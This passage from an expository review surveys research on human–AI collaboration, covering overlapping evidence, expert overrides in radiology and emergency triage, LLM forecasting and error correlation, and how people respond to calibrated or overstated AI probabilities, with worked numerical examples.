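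Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a theory of when each arrangement is best. They describe evidence as a large pool of small clues. The expert has some of the clues and the AI has some, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the expert already has. The expert estimates a quantity and wrongly treats the AI as independent. Let h and a be the strength of the expert's and the AI's evidence, each proportional to the number of clues, and s the strength of what everyone knows beforehand. The assisted expert's average squared error is then

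1/T + 2λa/T², where T = s + h + a.

The first term is the error if the AI really were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. If less than half of the AI's evidence is redundant, even a weak AI helps. With more overlap, a weak AI does harm. For example, if two thirds of the AI's clues are redundant and s and h are both 1, the errors are:

| Strength of AI's evidence | Expert alone | AI alone | Expert who ignores overlap | Expert who allows for it |
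|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

An expert who ignores the overlap should work alone when the AI is weak, use the AI when it is nearly as strong as they are, and leave the decision to the AI when it is stronger. If the overlap were above three quarters, this expert would never do better with the AI than the better of the two alone. An expert who allows for the overlap has the lowest error in every row.

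Amin and colleagues conclude that the AI alone must eventually perform best if it keeps improving and people keep ignoring the overlap between its clues and theirs. But if the AI has no access to some clues, such as those found only at the bedside, it may run out of new ones before it reaches that point. Training an AI to predict what experts miss, as Amin and colleagues suggest, would reduce the overlap and make its advice more useful to the experts.

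### Looking less carefully

So far the expert's own evidence has been the same with and without the AI, but an expert might stop looking for evidence once the AI has given an answer. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows that stopping early can lead to worse decisions even when the AI is never wrong and the expert reasons perfectly.

In their example, a doctor chooses whether to treat patients of three kinds.

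| Kind of patient | Share | Benefit of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment is dangerous | 60% | −3 |
| Severe illness | 10% | 3 |

Without an AI, the doctor finds it worthwhile to run tests. Patients benefit by 0.364 on average, and the effort of testing lowers the doctor's own payoff by 0.244.

An AI then identifies every severe case without error. The doctor treats those patients, for an average benefit of 0.1 × 3 = 0.300. Treatment is dangerous for two out of three of the other patients, so treating them all would do more harm than good. Testing them to find the mild cases is no longer worth the effort, so the doctor stops. Patients are 17.6% worse off because some with mild illness who used to get treatment no longer do. The doctor is better off because they save the effort of testing.

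A better AI doesn't necessarily prevent this. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some advice has this effect, there is a way to go from no advice to steadily more informative advice that first makes decisions worse and then improves them.

They also prove that the effect can't occur when only two states are possible, such as a finding being present or absent, if the effort of looking is proportional to how much it reduces uncertainty. The radiologists did worse on single findings when the AI was uncertain, so this theory is unlikely to explain their results. The radiologists also spent about 4% more time per patient with the AI. However, an X-ray can show many findings, and a prediction about one could still draw attention away from another.

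Evidence from ordinary hospital work is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies 117,063 scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. In one hospital system, 389 radiologists read the scans. Between August 2019 and July 2022, eight sites introduced an AI that marks each scan as showing a clot or not.

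| | Before the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per radiologist per month | 5.3 | 10.4 |
| Hours from order to diagnosis | 3.57 | 3.72 |
| Scans diagnosed as showing a clot | 10.1% | 10.3% |

Death rates were also roughly unchanged. These figures are no evidence that radiologists became careless, but they can't rule it out. The time from order to diagnosis includes waiting, so it doesn't measure how long a radiologist looked at the scan. The share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, so the mix of patients may also have changed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave estimates of the AI's causal effect to future work.

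### Do the errors last?

The case for keeping people and AI apart would be weaker if experts learned to use the AI better. Radiologists in the embolism study did change their behaviour, rejecting about 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off.

This could mean that they learned how reliable the AI was, or that they stopped questioning it. Follow-up scans don't show which explanation is right. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot but the AI had predicted none, and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that the second scan showed no clot. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or the clot may have dissolved before the second scan.

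On average, radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. The AI alone found a clot in 1.7% of scans, and the radiologist alone found one in 1.6%. The agreement rates differ mainly because the AI marked only about one scan in ten as positive, so a similar number of disagreements is a much larger share of its positive results. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues instead take the difference as a sign that radiologists accept negative results more readily.

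High agreement doesn't contradict the underweighting in the X-ray experiment. Two readers of the same scan will often agree without influencing each other, and the hospital records don't show what the radiologists would have concluded without the AI. The records do show that radiologists' first reactions to an AI poorly predict how they will treat it two years later. About 60% of the participants in the X-ray experiment had used AI tools before, but they had seen only 50 examples from this one.

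It is also uncertain whether the same two errors occur with other people and other kinds of advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people in the United States to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. Participants gave a probability, saw an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of before-and-after probabilities.

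People moved the most when they had been confident and the AI contradicted them. The formula used for the radiologists implies that confident people would move less than uncertain ones in response to such advice. If advice triples the odds, someone at 50% moves to 75%, but someone at 5% moves only to 14%. Kovach and colleagues fitted a version of this formula that also assumes people ignore overlap, and it predicted the average responses less well than two rival models.

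In one of those models, people ask whether their belief is already consistent with the AI's verdict and change it only if it isn't. The data partly support this. After an "over 21" verdict, people who already put the probability of that above about 62% hardly changed it on average. They would have become more confident if they had counted the AI's agreement as independent confirmation. However, fewer than half of the participants individually showed a clear cut-off.

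In both experiments, people moved towards the AI's advice, but the results differed when the advice confirmed their opinion. The kind of advice may explain the difference. The radiologists saw a probability, which they could combine with their own, while the people judging ages saw only a verdict and had no medical expertise. If a hospital replaced its AI's probabilities with simple alerts, it therefore couldn't assume that its radiologists would keep making the errors that Agarwal and colleagues estimated.

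## Testing what expert and model add to each other: emergency triage and forecasting

In the X-ray experiment, a formula that combined radiologists' unaided judgments with the AI's predictions did better than the AI alone, but the radiologists gained nothing on average from seeing those predictions. So combining an expert's judgment with a model's prediction can help even when showing the expert the prediction doesn't. Comparing their average accuracy doesn't show whether combining them would help, because a doctor who is right less often than a model may still be right about the patients the model gets wrong.

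### Patients that no algorithm can tell apart

Suppose the two patients in each of several pairs have identical records. An algorithm that uses only the records must give both patients in a pair the same forecast. If a doctor does better than chance at picking which of the two is ill, the doctor knows something that isn't in the records.

Identical records are rare, so Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use groups of patients who only look alike to a chosen class of algorithms, such as all small decision trees. A group S is α-indistinguishable if

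|Cov(f(x), y | x is in S)| ≤ α, for every algorithm f in the class.

The covariance is positive if the event tends to happen where the forecast is high, negative if it tends to happen where the forecast is low, and zero if neither is true. The algorithms may sort patients well into groups, but within a group their forecasts are almost no help in telling who is ill. Methods for multicalibration can find such groups. The test is whether the expert's judgment still covaries with the outcome within such a group.

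A calibrated model gave each of the earlier 400 patients a risk of 40% or 60%, and a doctor recorded low or high suspicion for each. If the class contains only this model, the groups are the patients at 40% and those at 60%.

| Patients | Infected, low suspicion | Infected, high suspicion | Covariance of suspicion and infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95 of 200 | 105 of 200 | 0.0125 |
| Model at 40% | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.20 |
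| Model at 60% | 95 of 100 | 25 of 100 | −0.175 |

The doctor's suspicion looks almost worthless over all 400 patients, but it is very informative within each group. In the 60% group, the patients the doctor suspects of having the condition are less likely to have it than the others.

To use the expert's judgment, Alur and colleagues fit a straight line in each group that predicts the outcome from that judgment. Where the covariance is zero, the line is flat and the forecast stays at the group's average, so the expert counts only where they add something. The squared error in each group is then lower than that of any algorithm in the class by at least

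4 × (covariance of the expert's judgment and the outcome)² − 2α.

This is because no algorithm in the class can improve on the group's average by more than 2α. The line improves on the average by the squared covariance divided by the variance of the expert's judgment. The variance of a number between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so this gain is at least four times the squared covariance. For the 400 patients, α is zero and the gains are 0.16 and 0.1225, which reduces the Brier score from 0.24 to about 0.10.

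The covariance can also show that the algorithms can't replace the expert. Alur and colleagues prove that if the algorithms give yes-or-no answers and one of them accounts for everything the expert's judgment reveals about the outcome in a group, the covariance in that group is at most √(α/2), or 0.05 if α is 0.005. A larger covariance means that no algorithm in the chosen class accounts for everything the expert's judgment reveals. The expert may have learned something by examining the patient, or may have read the same record better than these algorithms can. In the second case, a better algorithm could match the expert.

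### Emergency triage

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three US hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. A doctor had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score is meant to help with this decision. It runs from 0 to 23 and is based on nine items, such as blood pressure and pulse. Guidelines classify patients who score 0 or 1 as safe to send home.

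The study treats admission as a prediction that the patient will need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and have to come back within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Right decisions | Bad outcomes caught | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
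| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Decisions based on the score are right more often than the doctors' decisions at each of these thresholds, mainly because the doctors admitted nearly everyone to avoid missing a bad case. Do the doctors still know something that isn't captured in the score?

The strictest version of the test groups patients only if they match on all nine items. This divides the 2,893 patients set aside for building the groups into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. The doctors seemed to add information on average, but the test could not show for which patients. Grouping patients by score alone gives bigger groups, and the doctors' decisions were still informative at most scores. But a better algorithm might be able to extract the same information from the nine items.

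As a compromise, Alur and colleagues chose the class of all decision trees with at most three successive questions about the nine items or the score, which gave seven groups. Among the 724 patients held back for testing, the doctors' decisions still correlated with the outcome within these groups, so the doctors had information that no such tree could provide. But adding the doctor's decision improved the forecasts very little, lowering the mean squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

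Admission can affect the recorded outcome because patients in hospital are easier to treat urgently, which is one reason for caution. The study reduces this problem by counting patients who were sent home and came back. The problem is also smaller because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, decided whether admitted patients needed treatment for the bleeding.

The groups also suggest a simple kind of policy: in each one, admit everyone, send everyone home, or leave the decision to the doctor. Three choices in seven groups make 2,187 policies. Two of them show the range:

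| Policy | Decisions automated | Bad outcomes caught | Others admitted needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor decides except in the highest-risk group | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Doctor decides in one group only | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

The cautious policy admits everyone in the highest-risk group, which the doctors did anyway, so its results are identical to theirs. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 420 will have a bad outcome, the other policy would avoid about 136 needless admissions but miss about 10 more bad outcomes than the doctors. Alur and colleagues warn that it may be unsuitable for real use because, under the guidelines, an automated rule should catch at least 99% of bad outcomes. Admitting everyone with a score above 2 is almost as good, catching 97% of bad outcomes and needlessly admitting 57% of the other patients, so most of the policy's advantage doesn't come from the doctor.

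### Where eight algorithms agree

The X-ray study in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* found a larger set of cases where experts added information. It compared three radiologists with eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition. Both tried to recognise a partly or fully collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays, and their answers were judged against the majority verdict of five other radiologists. Over all 500 X-rays, the radiologists and algorithms did about equally well.

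On 148 of the X-rays, or 29.6%, all eight algorithms reported a collapse. They can't help anyone distinguish between these patients, but the radiologists could to some extent. The percentages that Alur and colleagues report correspond to 106 X-rays with a collapse and 42 without, which allows some further calculations:

| | Collapses recognised, of 106 | Clear lungs recognised, of 42 | Share with a collapse after "yes" | After "no" |
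|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 106 | 0 | 72% | – |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 79% | 49% |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 78% | 59% |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 74% | 47% |

The radiologists' judgments are more useful as an input to the forecast than as a replacement for it. A radiologist's "no" lowers the chance of a collapse from 72% to between 47% and 59%. But a hospital that replaced the algorithms' answers with radiologist 1's would get 107 of these X-rays right instead of 106, and with radiologist 2's it would get only 97 right.

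The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they must have noticed something in the image that the algorithms missed. Alur and colleagues expect doctors who can also examine the patient to add more. However, other radiologists decided what counted as a collapse, so any habits that radiologists share would also look like information the algorithms missed. Results were similar for two of four other conditions, and the remaining two had too few cases to be sure.

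People without special training can pass the test too. In another task, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a model. But people's guesses were still informative in all three subsets where decision trees with up to five questions in a row couldn't tell the photographs apart.

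### What the extra information is worth

Covariance doesn't show whether information would change a decision. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, therefore measure its value as a gain in utility. Let R(D) be the highest average utility that anyone could get by making the best use of the information in D. What a signal V adds to an agent's decisions D is then

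R(D and V) − R(D).

For the 400 patients, with a utility of 1 for each right decision and 0 for each wrong one, R is 0.50 without information, 0.525 with the doctor's suspicion, 0.60 with the model's number and 0.875 with both. The doctor's suspicion raises R by 0.025 by itself, but by 0.275 when added to the model's number. Amin and colleagues similarly point out that a rising benchmark score shows that an AI is worth more alone, whereas an expert assisted by the AI needs the two to have a high value together.

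If needless treatment and a missed collapse are equally harmful, following radiologist 1 adds only one right answer across the 148 X-rays. If needless treatment is twice as harmful, following the radiologist reduces the total harm from 84 units to 65.

With real data, Guo and colleagues train one model to predict the outcome from the expert's decisions alone and another to predict it from those decisions plus the new signal. They then compare the best decisions given each model's predictions. Calibration also matters here because the calculation treats both models' predictions as true probabilities.

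In a study of people trying to spot deepfake videos, an AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value that anyone could have extracted from the available information. Unaided people's judgments contained about 15%. The judgments of people who saw the AI's predictions contained about 30%, so people missed most of what the AI could have added.

Guo and colleagues also found in an online experiment that people benefited more from an AI when its predictions contained more information that their own judgments lacked. Explanations that showed which features of a case provided this extra information helped further, and they helped more than standard explanations, which show only what influenced the prediction.

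### When doctors overrule the AI

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) looks at the decisions people actually make. Suppose a doctor gives an answer, sees the AI's, and then makes a final decision, always keeping an answer they both gave. The final decisions are more accurate than the AI's answers if the doctor is right more often than wrong when overruling the AI. They are more accurate than the doctor's first answers if switching to the AI's answer corrects more mistakes than it causes.

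Campagner and colleagues checked these conditions in seven clinical studies. Switching to the AI's answer did more good than harm in all of them, so the difference lay in how doctors overruled it:

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Rightly overruled | Wrongly overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
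| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy: bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Doctors using the AI did better than doctors alone or the AI alone in three of the seven studies, the same three in which doctors alone were more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the other four a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its mistakes.

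The counts from those four studies suggest instead that doctors lost accuracy mainly by ignoring good advice. When the doctor had been wrong and the AI right, the doctor switched only 16% to 41% of the time. Doctors who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time. The AI was only simulated in five of the seven studies, including these four, and the largest gain came from a study with just 12 X-ray images.

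### Old checks and new cases

All these tests need past cases with known outcomes, and they assume that new cases will resemble the past ones. Alur and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method. Calibration has the same problem. Jessica Hullman explains that developers often calibrate a finished model by adjusting its probabilities to match the outcomes in held-out data. The model is then calibrated on that data, but not necessarily on new cases that differ from it.

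An expert may notice when the model no longer fits the patients, as Hullman suggests, but it takes time to confirm this from new outcomes. After 100 new patients with a forecast of 20%, the observed rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a hospital would have trouble detecting a rise in the true rate to 25%.

For a new model or task, there may be no record. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when an expert can safely use an AI without such a record. They imagine a scientist who wants to predict the results of experiments. Getting hundreds of predictions from a language model costs little, but running the experiments to check them is expensive.

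Let θ be the true result, h the expert's estimate and a the AI's prediction, all measured as deviations from their averages and, in the basic version, normally distributed. The estimate h is scaled to be the best guess at θ without the AI. The expert knows how all three vary and how h relates to the other two, but not how closely a follows θ.

Suppose the expert adds a fraction b of the AI's prediction to their own estimate, for a combined estimate of h + b × a. The expected squared error then changes by

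b² × Var(a) − 2b × Cov(θ − h, a).

For a small positive b, this is an improvement if a covaries positively with θ − h, the part of the truth that the expert's estimate misses. The expert needs this to hold for every quality the AI might have. Byun and Wilder show that a safe gain of this kind exists exactly when

γ < δ × Var(h | θ) / Var(h).

Here δ is the lowest covariance the expert thinks the AI could have with the truth. Var(h | θ) is the variance of the expert's error (the noise in h given the truth), and γ is the highest possible covariance between the expert's error and the AI's.

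Suppose the true results have a variance of 1, the expert's estimates a variance of 0.5 and the expert's errors a variance of 0.25. If the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 0.3, the error covariance must stay below 0.3 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.15. Without the AI, the expert's mean squared error is 0.5. If the AI's predictions also have a variance of 0.5, the best guaranteed improvements are:

| Highest error covariance | Covariance of expert's and AI's estimates | Guaranteed reduction in squared error |
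|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.15 or more | 0.30 or more | None |

The middle column gives a simpler form of the condition. Since Cov(θ − h, a) = Cov(θ, a) − Cov(h, a), the expert must be sure that the AI's predictions covary more with the truth than with the expert's own estimates. The expert can measure Cov(h, a) without running an experiment. Suppose it is 0.35. An AI whose covariance with the truth is 0.5 would then help, and one whose covariance is 0.3 would do harm, but the expert can't tell which of the two they have.

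If the expert's and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the expert can use the AI's prediction as long as its covariance with the truth is guaranteed to be positive, however small. An expert who knows exactly how good the AI is can improve the estimate with any prediction that isn't redundant, however the errors are correlated, though the prediction may need a negative weight. The radiologists' mistake of counting overlapping evidence twice is a separate problem, since Byun and Wilder's expert reasons perfectly and may still have to ignore a useful AI.

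The result extends to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund an experiment. The expert should overrule their own judgment only when the AI's prediction would justify doing so at every level of quality the AI might have. In simulations with strongly correlated errors, this rule helped only when the expert's signal was noisy.

### Do people and language models make the same mistakes?

Byun and Wilder measured how strongly the errors of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini correlated with human errors on two sets of questions. One came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares human and AI forecasts of future events, and included 7,383 human forecasts. The other asked for the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The correlation was positive on both sets. Byun and Wilder then tried prompts designed to make the models err differently from people, for example by telling them to correct likely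 human errors or to argue against the obvious answer.

| Questions and prompt | Error correlation | AI's squared error | Human forecasts, recalibrated | Safe combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, ordinary | 0.963 | 0.451 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian | 0.498 | 0.216 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| Surveys, ordinary | 0.216 | 0.0285 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
| Surveys, contrarian | −0.338 | 0.0351 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |

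Of 12 pairings of prompt and task, only the contrarian prompt on the survey questions made the correlation negative. This prompt made the AI's predictions less accurate, but combining them with people's predictions gave the best combined result, with an error 6.5% lower than people's alone. Someone who chose the prompt with the most accurate AI predictions would not have chosen this one.

The ForecastBench correlation may overstate how similar human and model reasoning is. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every yes-or-no question make identical errors without sharing any mistaken belief. The raw human forecasts also had a squared error of 0.514, worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would score on such questions, so these forecasts are a poor guide to the errors skilled forecasters make.

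Byun and Wilder conclude that developers should train models to complement people instead of relying on prompts. *ComplLLM* (2026) takes this approach, fine-tuning a language model to find information in a case that existing decisions don't yet reflect. On artificial data where the right answers were known, the fine-tuned model scored 0.67 out of 1 for matching the missing information to the right cases, compared with 0.42 for prompting alone and 0.38 for prompting with examples.

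Language models have become much better forecasters since GPT-5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that in September two AI models took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition open to people and machines. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points a year earlier. The 0.26-point difference is well within chance.

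The correlation between two forecasters' errors matters more when they are equally accurate. If their errors are equally large and have correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the mean squared error by (1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore reduces the mean squared error by 2% when the correlation is 0.96 and by 40% when it is 0.2.

Prediction markets are one likely source of shared errors. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' results on ForecastBench date from 2024, and notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the correlation comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's own earlier analysis. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse on market questions than the price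 they had been given, and that none was reliably better. The superforecasters were not reliably better than the price either. An expert who has already looked at the market price would learn almost nothing from an AI that repeats it.

An AI's good record on ordinary questions also doesn't settle how far to trust it on unusual ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts interviewed thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person. Like Byun and Wilder's scientist, a policymaker who asks such a question today can easily get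 many predictions but has hardly any outcomes to check them against.

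## How people read calibrated probabilities: two experiments

The best-response theorem assumes that someone who sees a forecast of 90% acts as if the chance were 90%. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles, suggests that many people don't. In their theory, a probability p counts in a decision with the weight

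w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is somewhat lower, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. In an international survey, γ was about 0.71 for Americans. With that value, a probability of 90% gets a weight of 0.928 / 1.123^1.41 = 0.79, since 0.9^0.71 is 0.928 and 0.1^0.71 is 0.195, which add up to 1.123.

| Probability shown | Weight in the decision |
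|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 79% |

Someone who reads forecasts this way can choose badly even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. For example, the umbrella user who hates carrying things should carry one only when the chance of rain is at least 70%. This user reads a forecast of 80% as 68% and leaves the umbrella at home. The average loss on such days is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Carrying the umbrella would reduce it to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

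### Showing 90% to convey 79%

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested a correction that runs the formula backwards. If people treat 90% as 79%, a system that wants them to act on 79% should display 90%. (The inverse has no simple formula, and the approximation they used is off by about one percentage point on average. It is less exact for high probabilities, and turns 79% into about 93%.)

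They trained one neural network to predict rain in Australia and another to predict whether borrowers would repay a loan. Each participant saw 20 cases with one of five displays:

- the network's original probabilities;
- calibrated probabilities;
- calibrated probabilities with the prospect theory correction;
- original probabilities with the correction;
- the same kind of numbers as in the third display, but with randomly chosen outcomes.

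In the rain task, 150 people (30 per display) imagined planning an outdoor activity and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel it. They then learned whether it had rained. In the loan task, 175 people (35 per display) read about a borrower and rated how likely they were to approve the loan. They then saw the prediction and could change their rating. After each case, participants in both tasks rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

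Calibration alone barely changed the correlation between people's ratings and the predictions. The correlation was marginally higher than with the original probabilities in the rain task and slightly lower in the loan task. Adding the correction to the calibrated probabilities raised it significantly in both tasks. Stated trust was lowest when the outcomes were random and didn't differ significantly between the other four displays.

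The result for calibration is less surprising given how little there was to correct. The original rain forecasts were off by only about 9 percentage points on average, and the loan predictions by 6. Correlation is also a poor way to detect the benefit of calibration. Forecaster C's 0% and 80% exaggerate B's 10% and 60%, but if someone carries an umbrella on exactly the days with the higher forecast, their decisions have a correlation of 1 with both sets of forecasts.

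The gain from the correction also has more than one possible explanation. The correction may have cancelled out people's weighting, as intended. But it also pushes the numbers towards 0% and 100%, and a wider spread of predictions raises a correlation if people's ratings are as noisy as before. The display with random outcomes shows that extreme numbers alone don't produce the gain when the predictions are worthless, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations when the predictions are good.

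### Following the model and deciding well

A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. The rain task set no penalty for cancelling or for getting wet, so no rating was right or wrong. In the loan task, though, a rating of 5 earned 10 cents if the borrower repaid and lost 10 cents otherwise, and a rating of 4 earned or lost 5 cents in the same way. Ratings of 1 and 2 were bets of 10 and 5 cents that the borrower would default, and a 3 earned nothing.

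Under these rules, a participant with nothing to go on except calibrated predictions should always choose 1 or 5, unless the chance of repayment is exactly 50%. Compare this with ratings that rise in step with the prediction:

| Chance of repayment | Rating in step | Average bonus | Best rating | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 8 cents | 1 | 8 cents |
| 30% | 2 | 2 cents | 1 | 4 cents |
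| 50% | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 70% | 4 | 2 cents | 5 | 4 cents |
| 90% | 5 | 8 cents | 5 | 8 cents |

The ratings that move in step with the predictions correlate perfectly with them and earn 20 cents, while the best ratings have a correlation of 0.95 and earn 24 cents. Nizri and colleagues compared the displays on correlation and trust, not on the bonuses people earned, so we can't tell from their results which display led to the best decisions. The gap between following the predictions and deciding well could be much larger for an expert who knows things the model doesn't.

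An earlier experiment, reported in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), did measure accuracy. It asked people to date paintings, recognise cities, detect sarcasm and guess incomes, then let them revise their answers after seeing advice. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated. People changed their answers in only about half of the cases.

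Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a person would respond to advice and by how much. They then searched for the way of displaying the AI's confidence that would lead to the best final answers. The display they found never changed which answer the AI recommended, but it greatly overstated the AI's confidence, even when the AI only slightly favoured one answer.

In new experiments, the overstated advice improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. The model hadn't been trained on the behaviour of British participants, but those who saw the overstated advice were still right 8.5 percentage points more often on paintings and 1.7 points more often on cities than others who saw the original confidence.

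The probable reason is that the advice was much more accurate than the people. It was right on 90% of the paintings, compared with 64% for people alone, and on 87% of the cities, compared with 71%. When the advice is that much better, almost anything that makes people follow it more often will improve their answers. The gains were smaller on sarcasm and incomes, where the advice was right 78% of the time and people alone were right 70% to 73% of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't test experts, and they say that their method can mislead users and isn't suitable for practical use.

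When an AI is only slightly more accurate than people, overstating its confidence can do harm. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) used photographs of cities that people recognised 65% of the time and an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI displayed an average confidence of 60% (underconfident), 70% (calibrated) or 80% (overconfident). In one experiment, people did ten practice tasks without feedback. In a second, the researchers told people before they practised which kind of AI they had, and then told them whether each practice answer was right.

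| AI's average confidence | Gain in accuracy, without help | Gain in accuracy, with help |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Without help, people who saw the overconfident display accepted more of the AI's wrong advice than those who saw the calibrated one, and people who saw the underconfident display rejected more of its correct advice.

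### A cautious model as a teacher

The experiments so far tested people while they could see the AI's number. The white blood cell experiment described earlier ended by testing what novices had learned from a 94% accurate classifier when they could no longer see its predictions. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* compares this final round with the first, before the novices had seen any predictions. In both rounds they gave the probability that each cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. In the first round they saw the right answer after each cell, and in the final round they could win a bonus that depended on their Brier score.

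The three groups differed only in how they saw the classifier's predictions in between. The classifier's original probabilities were about as cautious as a person's because its developers had trained it on human probability judgments.

| Display | Calibration error of the display | People's calibration error, before and after | Change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious | 0.036 | 0.063, 0.041 | +3.8 points |
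| Recalibrated | 0.005 | 0.062, 0.068 | +3.0 points |
| Answer only | – | 0.067, 0.067 | +2.6 points |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance.

People learned nothing about doubt from the better-calibrated display because it rarely showed them much. If a calibrated model is right 94% of the time, its confidence in its answers must average 94%, leaving 6 points of doubt. It can therefore have 20 points of doubt or more on at most 6/20 = 30% of the images. In this experiment, the recalibrated model gave a probability of at most 10% or at least 90% for over four fifths of the images. A perfect model would give only 0% and 100%, which is the same as revealing the answer, and earlier research found that this kind of feedback doesn't improve people's calibration.

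The novices needed a different example because they were overconfident. They were right about 70% of the time, but almost half of the probabilities they gave in the first phase were at most 10% or at least 90%. When they gave a probability of 95%, the cell was a blast only about 70% of the time, according to a curve fitted to their answers. After practice with the cautious display, this rose to about 83%.

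They seem to have learned a general level of caution. To check whether they had also learned which cells were hard, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* recalibrated everyone's answers from before and after. The recalibrated answers stay the same if someone merely moves every answer towards 50%, but spread out more if that person has learned to tell easy cells from hard ones. The spread increased only slightly, and no more for people who had seen probabilities than for those who had seen only answers.

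This kind of imitation can also make people's calibration worse, as it did for most participants in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) when their confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's. A cautious display helps overconfident novices but could make a well-calibrated doctor too hesitant.

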